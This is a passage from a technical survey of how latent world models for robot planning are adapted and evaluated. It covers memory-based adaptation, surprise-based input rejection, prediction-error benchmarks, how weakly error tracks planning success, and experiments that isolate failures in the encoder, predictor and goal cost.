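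*LeMémoire* (Pinon, Orsini and colleagues, 2026) adapts without changing any weights. It stores every executed transition in a memory, along with the original predictor's error on it. A small network compresses this memory into 16 numbers that describe the current physics, and the predictor receives them as an extra input. Training uses recordings from thousands of versions of a task with different friction, damping, inertia or motor response. For PushT, training also uses the true physical settings, though the model never receives them during a test.

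This is still an adaptive test, even without gradient steps, because the model learns about the changed world from its own actions. Pinon and colleagues ran 150 episodes in each of 82 conditions across PushT, Reacher and Cube, and the memory persisted throughout each condition. Some conditions are inside the training range and some are outside it, such as friction of 2.0 when training stopped at 0.75. Others introduce a new kind of change, such as a tilted table, or combine several changes. The table shows the success rate on PushT, in percent, with LeWM as the base model.

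| Model | In range | Out of range | New kind of change | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original LeWM, trained on one world | 64.9 | 54.3 | 76.5 | 32.7 |
| Trained on many worlds, no memory | 56.3 | 50.3 | 66.5 | 32.0 |
| The same, with AdaJEPA | 55.0 | 48.8 | 65.0 | 30.0 |
| LeMémoire | 86.3 | 72.3 | 84.5 | 53.2 |
| LeMémoire, memory cleared every episode | 67.9 | 59.8 | 75.2 | 42.0 |
| LeMémoire, memory from another world | 58.1 | 60.9 | 79.7 | 19.8 |

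Training on many worlds without a memory made the model worse because it predicts an average over the worlds, like the predictor that had to predict one speed for two agents of different mass. The last row is good evidence that the model uses its memory, since under combined changes it did worse with another world's memory than with none. Memory did not help on Cube with LeWM, where in-range success stayed about the same and success under new kinds of change fell from 66.4% to 61.4%.

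AdaJEPA does poorly in this table largely because of the protocol. As in the stable-worldmodel tests, the agent plans only twice per episode, so only one update can affect a plan. When Pinon and colleagues ran AdaJEPA's released code in its own setting, with many replans, it raised success from 50.7% to 80.7%. Carrying AdaJEPA's updates across episodes lowered PushT success by 21 to 59 points. This does not necessarily contradict JEPA-TTT, which also trains on a growing store of old transitions, plans with a learned score and replans every five steps. A version of AdaJEPA with stored transitions avoided the drop but gained almost nothing over the frozen model.

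A persistent memory can also become outdated. When the world switched every 25 episodes, LeMémoire succeeded in 56.8% of episodes with its full memory and 66.3% when it read only the last 50 transitions. The frozen model without memory succeeded in 51.0%.

### Using surprise to ignore bad input

All these methods change the model's expectations when a prediction is wrong. But if a camera is failing, it may be better to distrust the image. Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues, in *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, use DreamerV3's surprise to judge when to do this. Surprise is the gap between the state the model expected before an observation and the state it infers afterwards. The researchers found that surprise grows with the amount of noise.

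An agent with several sensors searches for the subset that produces the least surprise and ignores the rest. Training prepares it for this by randomly hiding sensors. An agent with one sensor measures the model's reconstruction error on each frame. If the error is more than five standard deviations above its normal average, the agent tries to denoise the frame and checks again. If the error is still too high, it discards the frame and acts on its own prediction until a trustworthy frame arrives.

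Zollicoffer and colleagues tested this in the driving simulator CARLA and in Safety Gymnasium, a set of navigation tasks with penalties for unsafe behaviour. They added glare, jitter, blocked views and other faults. In the tests with several sensors, they always left at least one intact. In CARLA's four-lane task with a single sensor, the method scored highest under every type of noise they tested. They also applied the single-sensor version to Cosmos, a video-generating world model, after corrupting 75% of the input frames. A video-quality score rose from 0.755 to 0.810, but it rates how the video looks and doesn't measure planning.

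Rejecting frames helps only if good ones keep arriving. Under a lasting corruption, the agent would have to rely on its own predictions, and their errors would build up. The agent also can't tell from surprise alone whether an image is corrupted or the physics has changed. If a motor starts turning the wrong way, the images are surprising but accurate, and LeMémoire stores this kind of error as evidence about the new physics. An agent that discarded those images would lose the information it needs to adapt.

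## What prediction error and success rates do and do not show

Most of the tests so far measure a success rate, which depends on the planner as well as the model. An alternative is to leave out the planner and check the model's predictions directly.

### Testing a model without a planner

In *SmallWorlds*, Li, Xia and colleagues (2025) built ten physics scenes that each isolate one kind of motion, such as free fall, a pendulum or a spinning top. The scenes have no goal or reward. The model receives the objects' exact positions and velocities and the forces applied to them. After 10 real steps, it has to predict the next 90 from the actions alone, and it is scored by mean squared error.

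Li and colleagues trained four kinds of network on randomly collected episodes: DreamerV3's recurrent predictor, a transformer, a diffusion model (which produces a sequence by removing noise in stages) and MoSim, which learns how fast the state changes. On a steadily rotating body, MoSim's error was 0.00000013 and DreamerV3's was 0.084. On the Atari game Pong, MoSim was the worst of the four. Its error also grew exponentially in long rollouts, which they attributed to its predicting each state from the previous one alone.

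A test like this can show which kind of motion a model has failed to learn and how quickly its rollouts drift. The scenes are deterministic and the model is given the full state, so neither chance nor missing information can explain an error. But the test can't reveal a fault in an image encoder, because these networks take no images as input. Because the actions are random, it also doesn't measure how accurate a model is on the actions a planner would choose. The errors depend on the scene as much as on the model. DreamerV3's predictor had an error of 342 on the spinning top and 0.8 on a circling ball. On the top, the error eventually fell as rollouts got longer, probably because the top had come to rest.

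*WorldModelGym* (2026), from the AI company Reka, measures how much a world model's errors matter to an agent that relies on it. Reka supplies a frozen, trained policy for each task. The policy first plays the task normally and earns an average return R₁. It then plays again, seeing only the frames that the world model predicts while its actions still take effect in the real environment, and earns a return R₂. The score, called return retention, is R₂/R₁. A policy that earns 200 from real frames and 150 from predicted ones has a retention of 0.75. The model receives the real observations again at fixed intervals, because in a random environment it may predict a valid future that didn't happen.

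If the model puts an object in the wrong place, the policy reacts to the wrong scene and the return falls. The benchmark also records the step at which the prediction diverges from reality. It needs only one prediction per real step, whereas a sampling planner scores around 10,000 candidate rollouts. It also works for video generators that have no latent goal cost. LeWorldModel and DINO-WM would need an added decoder to draw the frames, and the decoder's errors would be counted as the model's.

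The main weakness is that the model only has to predict what happens when a competent policy acts. If the goal-seeking expert in the one-number world were the frozen policy, the predictor that ignores the action and always steps towards 0 would get a perfect retention of 1, even though it is useless to a planner, as shown earlier. Starting from −3, it would predict −2 and then −1, which is what really happens when the expert acts.

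### How closely error tracks success

Researchers often choose between versions of a model by prediction error, assuming that the more accurate version will also plan better. Lambert and colleagues (2020) showed that this assumption can fail in reinforcement learning. They found that one-step prediction quality did not reliably correlate with control performance, and called the problem objective mismatch because the model is trained to predict but used for control. In *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, Cheung and He (2026) recount this history and ask whether the mismatch also affects latent models.

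Maes and colleagues tested LeWorldModel (LeWM) and PLDM by planning on PushT at four levels of shift: the expert trajectories used for training, held-out expert trajectories, random-policy trajectories, and random-policy trajectories with colours, shapes, sizes and other factors all changed. At each level they ran 256 trajectories and plotted the prediction errors of successful and failed plans separately. Errors rose with the shift, but at every level the errors of successful and failed plans largely overlapped. Maes and colleagues conclude that planning fails mainly because the inputs are unfamiliar, rather than because of the size of the error.

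The overlap supports only part of that conclusion. Within one level of shift, the size of the prediction error is a poor guide to whether a plan will succeed. The level of shift can't explain why some plans succeed and others fail either, because all 256 trajectories share it. Evidence that unfamiliar input causes failures therefore has to come from comparing levels, but the error also changes between levels.

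Suppose that plans in a familiar setting all have a prediction error of 1 and succeed 90% of the time, while plans in an unfamiliar setting all have an error of 3 and succeed 50% of the time. Within each setting, successes and failures have the same error, so error does not distinguish them. But if we pool equal numbers of plans from both settings, the successes have an average error of about 1.7 and the failures about 2.7, and error predicts failure exactly as well as unfamiliarity does. To separate the two, an evaluation would need unfamiliar scenes that the model predicts well, or familiar ones that it predicts badly.

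The error in these plots is also an average over one trajectory per attempt, so it leaves out the thousands of other candidates the planner compared. It does not show whether an error is the same for all candidate actions or differs between them.

Cheung and He ran a more direct test by reducing the error and checking whether planning improved. They first had to measure error in units comparable across models. They trained a small decoder to read the physical state, such as the block's position and angle, from the encodings of real images, then froze it and applied it to the model's predictions. The decoder also makes some error on the encoding of the real next image, and only the error beyond that comes from the predictor.

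The released LeWM models were trained for five more epochs with three random seeds. The table shows the results on PushT. The third column covers only attempts in which the block starts in an area where the recordings are sparse.

| Extra epochs | Error in predicted state | Success, sparse regions | Success, all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00334 | 80.0% | 90.0% |
| 1 | 0.00227 | 89.2% | 94.4% |
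| 2 | 0.00211 | 85.8% | 93.6% |
| 3 | 0.00207 | 86.7% | 94.2% |
| 4 | 0.00203 | 88.3% | 94.7% |
| 5 | 0.00201 | 87.5% | 94.7% |

The first epoch cut prediction error by 32% and raised the success rate by 4.4 points. After that, the error kept falling but the success rate stayed flat. Across the fifteen models from epochs 1 to 5, the correlation between the two was −0.010. Cheung and He conclude that the relationship saturates.

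That near-zero correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. After the first epoch, the error fell by only another 8% of its starting value. At the first epoch's ratio of success gained to error reduced, this would have raised the success rate by about one point. Each model's score comes from 150 attempts, and at a success rate of 94%, chance alone moves the score by about two points. The correlation would probably have been close to zero even if better accuracy had kept raising success at the same rate.

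The comparison between tasks is better evidence. On TwoRoom, continued training cut prediction error by 93%, while success changed by −0.7 points (95% interval −4.2 to +3.1). Most of that added accuracy was evidently unnecessary for planning, although LeWM already solves most TwoRoom attempts and had limited room to improve. On PushT, a 40% cut in error came with a 4.9-point gain in success. On Cube, the measured error hardly changed because nearly all of it was already present in the encodings of real images or came from the decoder.

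Lower prediction error does go with higher success when we compare regions of the table instead of training epochs. Cheung and He divided the PushT table into an 8 × 8 grid and counted how often the block appeared in each cell of the recordings. In a larger evaluation with ten planning seeds, the original LeWM succeeded 18 percentage points more often from the densely recorded regions than from the sparse ones (interval 2 to 39). It also predicted the block's position more accurately in the dense regions.

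Sparse data may not be the whole reason. The sparse cells lie near the edge of the table, on average 161 pixels from the centre against 39 for the dense ones, and a pusher has less room to get behind a block there. Cheung and He resampled the training data to raise the share from sparse regions from 27% to 44%, and found no detectable change in block-position error or success rate in those regions. But resampling only repeats existing recordings, so their result doesn't rule out a benefit from new ones.

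### Errors that change the decision

An average error weights every part of the state equally, however little the task depends on it. Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, tested how much this matters in a small gridworld where an agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. The state has twelve numbers: six describe things the task depends on, such as the agent's position and whether it holds the key, and six describe distractions, such as a colour and wandering objects.

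One experiment tested 55 models. Forty-eight were the true rules with noise added, in different amounts for the relevant and irrelevant numbers, and seven were trained neural networks. The planner tried every sequence of up to four moves and scored the predicted states by their exact value. Success rate had a rank correlation of −0.25 with total error and −0.84 with error on the relevant numbers. Two models with total errors of 0.151 and 0.152 had success rates of 97% and 37%.

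This result follows partly from the design, because the planner uses only the six relevant numbers, so noise in the others can't affect it. The usual goal cost counts every number in the latent state, so a wrong prediction about the background changes the cost even when the background is irrelevant to the task. Wang, Fan and Huang accept that such errors can harm a planner that uses this cost, but regard this as a defect of the planner.

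Neither error measure correctly ranked the seven trained networks by planning success. Both had a correlation of +0.43 with success, so networks with larger errors tended to plan better, though seven networks are too few to establish a pattern. The network trained to predict only the relevant numbers had the lowest error on those numbers but succeeded 4% of the time, because its rollouts drifted away from its training data.

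Another network learned from 12,000 random moves, which almost never included picking up the key. At the moment of pickup, it predicted 0.19 for the number that records whether the agent holds the key, and the door opens only above 0.5. The door therefore stayed shut in every rollout, and the agent never succeeded. The network's total error still matched that of noisy models that succeeded 97% of the time, because the error on this rare event barely affected the average.

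Which errors matter also depends on the task. In a second task, the colour determined which of two goals was safe and which was a hazard. A model with noise on the colour succeeded 97% of the time in the first task and 82% in the second. This is a problem for world models promoted as able to handle new tasks without retraining, because no single error score can rank them for all of those tasks. Outside a gridworld, someone also has to work out which parts of the state matter. Wang, Fan and Huang tried to estimate this from data and failed.

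### Accuracy where the planner looks

The planner, as described earlier, tends to lead the model to states and actions that the recordings don't contain. You, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models*, prove how prediction errors there limit the quality of a plan. Let Ĉ(u) be the predicted-outcome cost of a plan u and C(u) its real-outcome cost. The planner picks the plan û with the lowest Ĉ, while u* is the plan that is really best. Then

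C(û) − C(u*) ≤ 2 × the largest |Ĉ(u) − C(u)| among the candidates

We write g for the largest gap between a plan's predicted and real cost. The planner's choice had a predicted cost no higher than the best plan's, and each of those two predictions is off by at most g, so the real cost of the choice is at most 2g higher than the best plan's. On the invented arm, candidate B had a predicted cost of 0.25 and a real cost of 4.25, a gap of 4. Candidate A was the best, with a real cost of 2. The planner chose B, whose real cost was 2.25 higher, within the limit of 8.

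The limit depends on the worst error among the candidates. Validation error is an average over recorded data, so it puts no limit on the error for candidates that lead outside that data. You and colleagues use "hole" for a plan whose predicted cost is low but whose true cost is high. Overestimating the cost of the best plan can also do harm, and their own inequality has a second term for it, so their claim that only holes do harm goes too far. If the arm's model had predicted a cost of 5 for A instead of 2, a planner choosing between A and C would have chosen C, at a cost of 4, even though the model had underestimated neither.

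In their planning experiments, models trained with different random seeds differed by up to fourteen points in success rate. One-step error on validation data was essentially uncorrelated with these differences, but accuracy on the states that the planner's candidates could reach did track them. This is the most direct evidence that it matters which states are used to measure accuracy.

You et al. also claim that the correlation between validation error and success must approach zero once the candidates leave the recorded data. Their proof shows only that a low validation error guarantees nothing there. Validation error and success can still improve together, as they did in Cheung and He's first epoch. The inequality also assumes that the goal cost measures the task correctly. If the encoder left out the block, the predicted and real costs could agree perfectly while the planner ignored the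 block.

In *Skill-JEPA*, Couso Coddou, Liu and colleagues (2026) made the planner's candidate actions resemble the training data. CEM normally draws its first candidates from a Gaussian distribution, so the commands for a four-legged robot's eight joints are unrelated to one another. They trained a network to compress each chunk of four recorded actions into a short code that depends on the robot's current state. A penalty during training makes these codes follow the same Gaussian that CEM draws from. The planner then searches over codes, and a decoder turns each one into actions like those recorded in similar states.

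They measured LeWM's prediction error on recorded actions and on the planner's first candidates. With ordinary actions, the error was several times as large on the candidates as on the recordings. The version with codes was no more accurate on the recordings, and was sometimes the least accurate of the three versions tested. On the planner's candidates it was the most accurate, except on PushT beyond 40 steps. Averaged over three models and four tasks, the codes raised success from 42% to 62% at goals 80 steps away. Without the penalty that matches the codes to the Gaussian, the codes no longer helped, and planning was clearly worse than with ordinary actions on three of the four tasks.

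Better predictions may not explain the whole gain. Candidates that resemble recorded behaviour are also more likely to include a working plan, so the codes also help the search. On PushT, success improved even at distances where the model was no more accurate on the candidates. Couso Coddou and colleagues also tried a planner that draws one batch of codes and keeps the best, without refinement. This planner beat full CEM over ordinary actions in 13 of 16 combinations of task and distance.

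### Why a success rate cannot assign blame

Even if prediction error is an unreliable guide, success rates alone are not enough to judge models, because they are noisy. Cheung and He found that the success rate of the same unmodified model differed by up to 26 points between evaluation seeds, with 50 trajectories per seed. Min and colleagues compared one fine-tuning method with two others using 256 paired episodes per task, and all eight confidence intervals for the differences included zero.

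A world model can also be inaccurate even when the agent's success rate is high. Reka points out that an agent trained inside a world model can learn to avoid the situations the model gets wrong, and so earn a high return.

More episodes would reduce the noise, but they would not show what caused the failures. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Frontier*, prove this for agents that choose actions with a world model. They compare three returns: J*, the best that any policy could earn; J°, what this planner would earn if it could plan with the real world in place of the model; and Ĵ, what it earns with the model. The total loss then splits into two parts:

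J* − Ĵ = A + W, where A = J* − J° and W = J° − Ĵ

A is the loss that would remain if the planner had a perfect model, and W is the effect of the model's errors. W can be negative, because a wrong prediction may happen to lead a limited planner to a good plan.

Their theorem covers any loss c up to the largest reward available in one step. For each such c, there is a planner, a world model and a set of two-step worlds, one for every λ between 0 and c, in which A = λ and W = c − λ. The agent's episodes have the same probability distribution in all of these worlds, however many we record. Any method that estimates A from those episodes must have an average error of at least c/2 in at least one of these worlds, even if it knows the planner and the model exactly. A method that only has to decide between "all planner" and "all model" can't guarantee better accuracy than a coin toss. The result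 holds for planners that compute the best plan exactly and for planners that sample.

A made-up example shows how this can happen. A planner's search includes plans X and Y but not a third plan, Z. The model predicts a return of 0 for both X and Y, and the planner breaks the tie by executing X, which does return 0. Z would return 1. Y would return 1 − λ, but nobody has tried it.

If λ is 0, Y returns 1. A planner with a perfect model would have chosen Y, so the whole loss is due to model error. If λ is 1, Y returns 0, and a perfect model would not have helped because the planner never tests Z, so the loss is due to a search failure. The records are identical in both cases because they contain only X and its return of 0, which the model predicted correctly every time. Trying Y once would show which case holds.

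Zhu and colleagues ran a test with 400 pairs of small worlds that shared the same model and the same records but differed in one untried action. They attributed the loss correctly 50.25% of the time from the records alone, and 100% of the time with targeted trials of the missing actions.

The theorem shows that such worlds exist, but not that every failure is this ambiguous. A log may show that the model badly mispredicted the plan that the agent executed, as with candidate B on the invented arm. Even then, an evaluator needs the real outcomes of the other plans to know whether a correct model would have led to a better choice. Zhu and colleagues also treat the world model as one piece, so dividing W between an encoder and a predictor would take further tests.

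They propose checking each decision instead of the model as a whole, because a tiny error can reverse the ranking of two nearly equal plans, while a large one may be harmless if the plans differ greatly in value. The agent follows the model's suggestion only if the predicted advantage over its default behaviour is larger than an upper bound on the model's error for that comparison. In their small test worlds, this rule reduced the share of harmful decisions from 5.10% to 0.30%. Reliable checks need many more trials when plans are close, since halving the real advantage roughly quadruples the number needed.

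### A ladder of evidence

In *How Should World Models Be Evaluated?*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) surveyed how researchers test world models and arranged the tests in eight levels. Higher levels give more direct evidence that a model helps an agent make decisions. The last column shows the levels of some of the tests described so far.

| Level | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Does the output look realistic? | A video-quality score |
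| L1 | Does the prediction match held-out recordings? | Validation error |
| L2 | Does it fit the instruction and the scene? | Judging a generated video against a command |
| L3 | Does it obey physics and geometry? | Checking that objects don't pass through each other |
| L4 | Does changing the action change the outcome correctly? | Nudging an action and comparing the real and predicted changes |
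| L5 | Does the model predict reward or success accurately? | Checking whether a lower goal cost means real progress |
| L6 | Does it rank policies as reality does? | Comparing policies' success inside the model with their real success |
| L7 | Does using it improve decisions? | Planning success |

Yu and colleagues treat L0 to L3 as checks on the output, and L4 as the first real test of whether a model can be used to answer "what would happen if?" A model need not pass the levels in order. A latent model may plan well without producing any images, while a video model with convincing output may rank policies wrongly. They therefore advise against combining the levels into one score, in which good-looking video could offset a failure to respond to actions.

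Because L7 does not isolate the model, they suggest reporting it with results from L4 to L6. The ladder therefore ranks tests by how directly they show that a model is useful, not by how well they locate a fault. Planning success ranks highest, but it is worse at locating faults than the simple L4 test of nudging one action.

One of their proposed additions to L7 is the exploitability gap, which is the model's predicted return for the optimised policy minus the policy's real return. Agrawal and colleagues compare predicted and real costs, which is the same idea for a planner that minimises a cost. A large gap shows that the planner has exploited a mistake in the model. A small gap is evidence only about the plan that the agent executed. In the example with plans X, Y and Z, the gap is zero whether or not the model is to blame.

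Yu and colleagues also ask researchers to state which tasks, kinds of policy, actions, horizon and use a model is intended for. The horizon alone can change the result. In tests by Couso Coddou and colleagues, planning with ordinary actions reached 87% of goals 20 steps away but 42% of goals 80 steps away, so a score at the shorter distance is weak evidence about performance at the longer one.

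## Separating the encoder, the predictor and the goal cost

Zhu and colleagues proved that it isn't always possible to tell from an agent's records how much of a failure is due to the model and how much to the planner. In a simulator, an experimenter can get around this by replacing one part of the system with something known to be correct, running the rest unchanged, and checking whether the result improves. Researchers have done this with the encoder, the predictions, separate pieces of the prediction error, and the goal cost. These replacements don't isolate each part perfectly, because the encoder also determines what the goal cost measures, so it matters exactly what was held fixed.

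### Giving the predictor the true state

Nam and colleagues trained three predictors on the AnyGoal base recordings, using the simulator's true state in place of images. One has the same architecture as LeWM's predictor, one follows DINO-WM's, and one is a small version of DriftWorld. The state has 2 numbers in TwoRoom, 10 in PushT, 15 in Cube and 33 in Insert-Peg. The recordings, the test variants and the CEM planner are the same as for the image models. Because these models have no encoder, any performance drop that remains on a variant must have another cause.

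The table gives planning success in percent, with LeWM's scores from images for comparison.

| Task | LeWM, images | LeWM-style, true state | DINO-WM-style, true state | DriftWorld-style, true state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **TwoRoom** | 89.3 | 100 | 99.3 | 100 |
| TR-Route (free) | 80.7 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| **PushT** | 84.7 | 92.7 | 92.0 | 89.3 |
| Avoid-T (free) | 27.3 | 100 | 99.3 | 99.3 |
| Stack-T (contact) | 46.0 | 70.7 | 67.3 | 54.0 |
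| Anti-goal (contact) | 56.7 | 81.3 | 80.7 | 76.0 |
| **Insert-Peg** | 26.7 | 74.0 | 71.3 | 71.3 |
| Avoid-Peg (free) | 28.0 | 92.0 | 89.3 | 80.7 |
| Extract-Peg (contact) | 6.0 | 16.7 | 25.3 | 19.3 |
| **Cube** | 30.7 | 30.0 | 20.7 | 25.3 |
| Cube-Hop (free) | 7.3 | 95.3 | 58.0 | 78.7 |
| Cube-Diagonal (contact) | 27.3 | 18.7 | 11.3 | 18.7 |

All three predictors did at least as well on the free-space variants as on the base task. The clearest case is Avoid-T, where LeWM solved 27.3% from images and its predictor solved 100% from true states. Both used the same recordings and predictor design, so LeWM's lower score comes from its encoder or from the distances between its latent states.

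The LeWM-style predictor still did badly on the contact-rich variants, falling from 92.7% on PushT to 70.7% on Stack-T, and from 74.0% on Insert-Peg to 16.7% on Extract-Peg. Its rollout error after 25 simulator steps was 159 times the base error on Stack-T and 34 times on Extract-Peg. Comparing these multiples is misleading because the PushT base error is so small. The error rose from 0.0002 to about 0.04 on Stack-T, but from 0.05 to about 1.8 on Extract-Peg, which fits the much larger drop in performance there. The predictor is the most likely cause in both cases, but part of each drop may just reflect a harder task.

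Planning with true states doesn't give an upper bound on success from images. On the base Cube task, the LeWM-style predictor used true states and had an error of only about 0.0005, but it solved just 30% of attempts, while SMWM solved 72.7% from images. Nam and colleagues suggest that the geometry of the true state may suit the planner badly. One likely reason is that the goal cost covers all 15 state variables, including gripper opening, gripper velocity and the cube's orientation, although success depends on none of these three. A plan that puts the cube in the right place can therefore have a higher goal cost than one that misplaces it but matches the gripper better.

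This swap also changes the goal cost, because without the encoder the planner measures distances between true states instead of latent ones. That matters for TwoRoom, which Nam and colleagues use as their controlled case because its new route produces no unfamiliar images. Every image model had a lower 25-step error on TR-Route than on TwoRoom, but planning success still fell by about 9 points for LeWM, 17 for DriftWorld and 14 for IRASim. SMWM and DINO-WM stayed at 100%, and the three true-state predictors stayed above 99%.

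LeWM's drop alone is close to what chance could produce, but drops in all three imperfect models are harder to dismiss. Nam and colleagues conclude that a latent space can distort the differences a planner needs even when predictions in it improve. This experiment doesn't show whether the encoder loses the dot's exact position or keeps it but represents distances poorly.

### Scoring the same plans by what really happened

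The matched-candidate test from Min and colleagues keeps the encoder and the goal cost in place and replaces only the prediction:

1. Restore the simulator to one physical start, and take the 300 action sequences from the last round of LeWM's CEM search.
2. Execute all 300 from that same start, and record how far each leaves the object or agent from its goal. This is the physical error.
3. Compute each sequence's predicted-outcome cost and its real-outcome cost, with the same formula and the same goal image.
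4. Check how well each cost puts the 300 sequences in the order of their physical error.

If the real-outcome cost ranks the plans well and the predicted-outcome cost doesn't, the predictor has lost information that the encoder captured. If the real-outcome cost ranks them badly, the fault is in the encoder or the distance formula, and a perfect predictor wouldn't help.

Min and colleagues ran this from 64 starts per task with five models: LeWM, PLDM, DINO-WM, DreamerV3 and PreJEPA. DINO-WM and PreJEPA both train a predictor on frozen DINOv2 features. The numbers below are rank correlations with physical error, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

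| Task | LeWM, predicted | LeWM, real | Other four, predicted | Other four, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | 0.193 | 0.631 | 0.02 to 0.28 | 0.29 to 0.56 |
| TwoRoom | 0.060 | 0.300 | 0.08 to 0.14 | 0.32 to 0.71 |
| Reacher | 0.464 | 0.975 | 0.27 to 0.63 | 0.70 to 0.79 |
| Cube | 0.020 | 0.033 | 0.00 to 0.04 | −0.05 to 0.00 |

On Reacher, LeWM's encoder ranks real outcomes almost perfectly, but about half of that accuracy is lost when the predictor supplies the outcomes. PushT shows the same pattern with lower accuracy. The cost computed from real outcomes and the cost computed from predicted outcomes also favor almost entirely different plans. Their lists of the best 30 out of 300 plans share between 2.6 and 4.1 plans on average, while two random lists would share 3.

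Some of the error blamed on the predictor comes from missing input. When Min and colleagues gave PLDM's predictor every real past frame available on Reacher, its correlation rose from 0.444 to 0.718. A single frame doesn't show how fast the arm is moving.

Cube is the only task where replacing predicted outcomes with real ones didn't help any model. It changed the result by at most about 0.3 centimetres. The 30 plans with the lowest real-outcome cost left the cube 1.3 to 1.7 centimetres farther from its target, on average, than the 30 physically best plans in the pool. Ties in physical error don't explain this, since the correlations stayed near zero on new starts where all 300 physical errors differed. One possibility is that the planner is matching arm poses, because the latent distance also reflects the pose of the arm, which takes up much more of the picture than the cube, while the physical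 error counts only the cube's position.

Individual decisions on Cube can go wrong in either way. Zeng, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *PhyLatent*, restored the simulator to a planning step in failed LeWM rollouts and executed another plan from the planner's pool. In one case, the original plan left the cube 10 centimetres from the goal and the alternative left it 1.5 centimetres away. The real-outcome cost was lower for the failed plan (207) than for the successful one (345), which is a representation failure.

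In a second case, the costs computed from the real outcomes ranked the plans correctly, at 227 for the plan that failed and 81 for the one that worked. But the costs computed from the predicted outcomes were 2.9 and 55, so a prediction failure led the planner to choose the plan that failed. Zeng and colleagues picked these cases as illustrations, so we can't tell from them how often each kind of failure occurs.

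Min and colleagues also point to a related diagnostic, Jiaheng Chen's action-consistency transfer matrix, which compares the information about actions in encoded transitions with that in predicted ones. It tests whether the predictor preserves information about the action, not whether it ranks plans correctly.

### Why the best few plans are the hardest to rank

The correlation of 0.193 covers only the 300 candidates from the last round of search, when the planner has already discarded everything with a high predicted cost. The remaining plans have nearly equal predicted costs, so small errors change their order. The correlation therefore doesn't show that LeWM ranks arbitrary plans this badly.

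Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), who developed a re-ranking method called D-JEPA, executed 63 candidates from each of 96 PushT starts and compared their predicted and real latent costs. For LeWM, the rank correlation between the two costs was 0.90 over all 63 candidates, 0.62 over the 16 with the lowest predicted cost, and 0.11 over the lowest four. For TD-JEPA, whose training also accounts for progress over time, the correlation fell from 0.80 to 0.13.

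Part of this fall would occur even if the predictions were no worse for good plans than for others. If the true costs of 63 plans are the numbers 1 to 63 and each prediction is off by about 3, the predictions order the full list almost perfectly but the top four only weakly. A planner that executes its best candidate still depends on the ranking of those top few plans.

Planning suffered less than the correlation suggests. For each model, a failing plan had the lowest cost at 8 of the 96 starts even though a successful plan was available. When the top four candidates included both successes and failures, LeWM ranked the failure ahead in 49% of success-failure pairs, compared with 4% across all 63 candidates.

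### Splitting the error into a shared part and an action part

Prediction error can also be divided into a part that is the same for every action and a part that differs between actions. If a model predicts the block's final position two centimetres too far left for every plan, the error is all of the first kind. Error of the second kind can make one plan look better than another. Min and colleagues show that the squared error is exactly the sum of these two parts.

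Let z_j be the encoding of what actually happens under action sequence j, and p_j the model's prediction, for K action sequences from the same start. Their averages over the K sequences are z̄ and p̄.

1. The error for sequence j is e_j = p_j − z_j, and the average error is ē = p̄ − z̄.
2. Write each error as the average plus a remainder: e_j = ē + (e_j − ē).
3. Squaring this gives ‖ē‖² + ‖e_j − ē‖² + 2⟨ē, e_j − ē⟩, where the angle brackets are a dot product.
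4. Average over all K sequences. The remainders e_j − ē add up to zero, so the last term disappears.

What remains is

(1/K) Σ ‖p_j − z_j‖² = ‖p̄ − z̄‖² + (1/K) Σ ‖(p_j − p̄) − (z_j − z̄)‖²

The first term on the right is the shared part. The second is the action part, which measures how wrong the model is about the differences between actions.

Suppose the latent state is one number and two actions really lead to 1 and 3.

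| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Total error | Shared part | Action part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real outcome | 1 | 3 | | | |
| Model A | 4 | 6 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Model B | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Model B has a ninth of model A's error, but it can't help choose between the two actions because it predicts the same outcome for both. Model A predicts the difference between the outcomes exactly, and with a goal at 10 it correctly gives action 2 the lower cost.

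Model A's shared error can still lead to the wrong action. If the goal is 4.5, the real costs are 12.25 for action 1 and 2.25 for action 2, so action 2 is better. Model A predicts costs of 0.25 and 2.25, which favors action 1. The order reverses whenever the goal lies between the real average outcome, 2, and the predicted average, 5.

Let d = p̄ − z̄ be the shared error. It shifts the cost difference between candidates i and j by 2⟨d, p_i − p_j⟩. In the example, this shift is 2 × 3 × (4 − 6) = −12, which turns the true difference of 10 into −2. In a latent state with many dimensions, d can also be orthogonal to every difference between candidates. If all the predictions for the invented arm have the same gripper error and the candidates differ only in position, correcting that error doesn't change the ranking, however large the error is.

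### Repairing one part at a time

Min and colleagues used the split to make two artificial corrections. The first replaces the predicted average with the real one and keeps the predicted differences between plans. The second keeps the predicted average and uses the real differences. Everything else stays fixed, including the 300 candidates at each start. They tested both corrections on 256 new starts per task with PLDM, PreJEPA, DINO-WM and DreamerV3, for 16 combinations of model and task.

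The shared part of the error was larger than the action part in 14 of the 16 cases. In six of those 14, repairing the action part gave a better ranking and a better top 30 than repairing the shared part, even though it left more error. These six were PreJEPA on PushT, TwoRoom and Reacher, DINO-WM on Reacher, and DreamerV3 on PushT and TwoRoom, and the gain in rank correlation over the shared repair was between 0.14 and 0.29. Most of the remaining ten of the 16 were unresolved on at least one of the two decision measures, and none clearly favoured the shared repair on either.

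DINO-WM on Reacher shows that the largest part of the error can have little effect on ranking. In an earlier run with 64 starts, the shared part made up 92% of the error, but removing it only raised the rank correlation from 0.633 to 0.635. Removing the other 8% instead raised it to 0.836.

This comparison favours the action repair in one respect, because that repair uses 300 true vectors per start while the shared repair uses a single average. The comparison shows which error matters more for decisions, but not which would take less training to fix.

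A separate study of LeWM suggests the opposite. Min and colleagues rescored LeWM's own candidates under each repair, averaged the 30 best action sequences, as the planner does, and executed the average. The shared repair gave a lower final error on PushT, by the equivalent of about 1.4 pixels or 1.4 degrees, and on Reacher, by about 1.4 degrees of joint angle. Results on TwoRoom and Cube were inconclusive. On PushT and Reacher, the individual plans already tended to favor the shared repair, so averaging did not create the preference.

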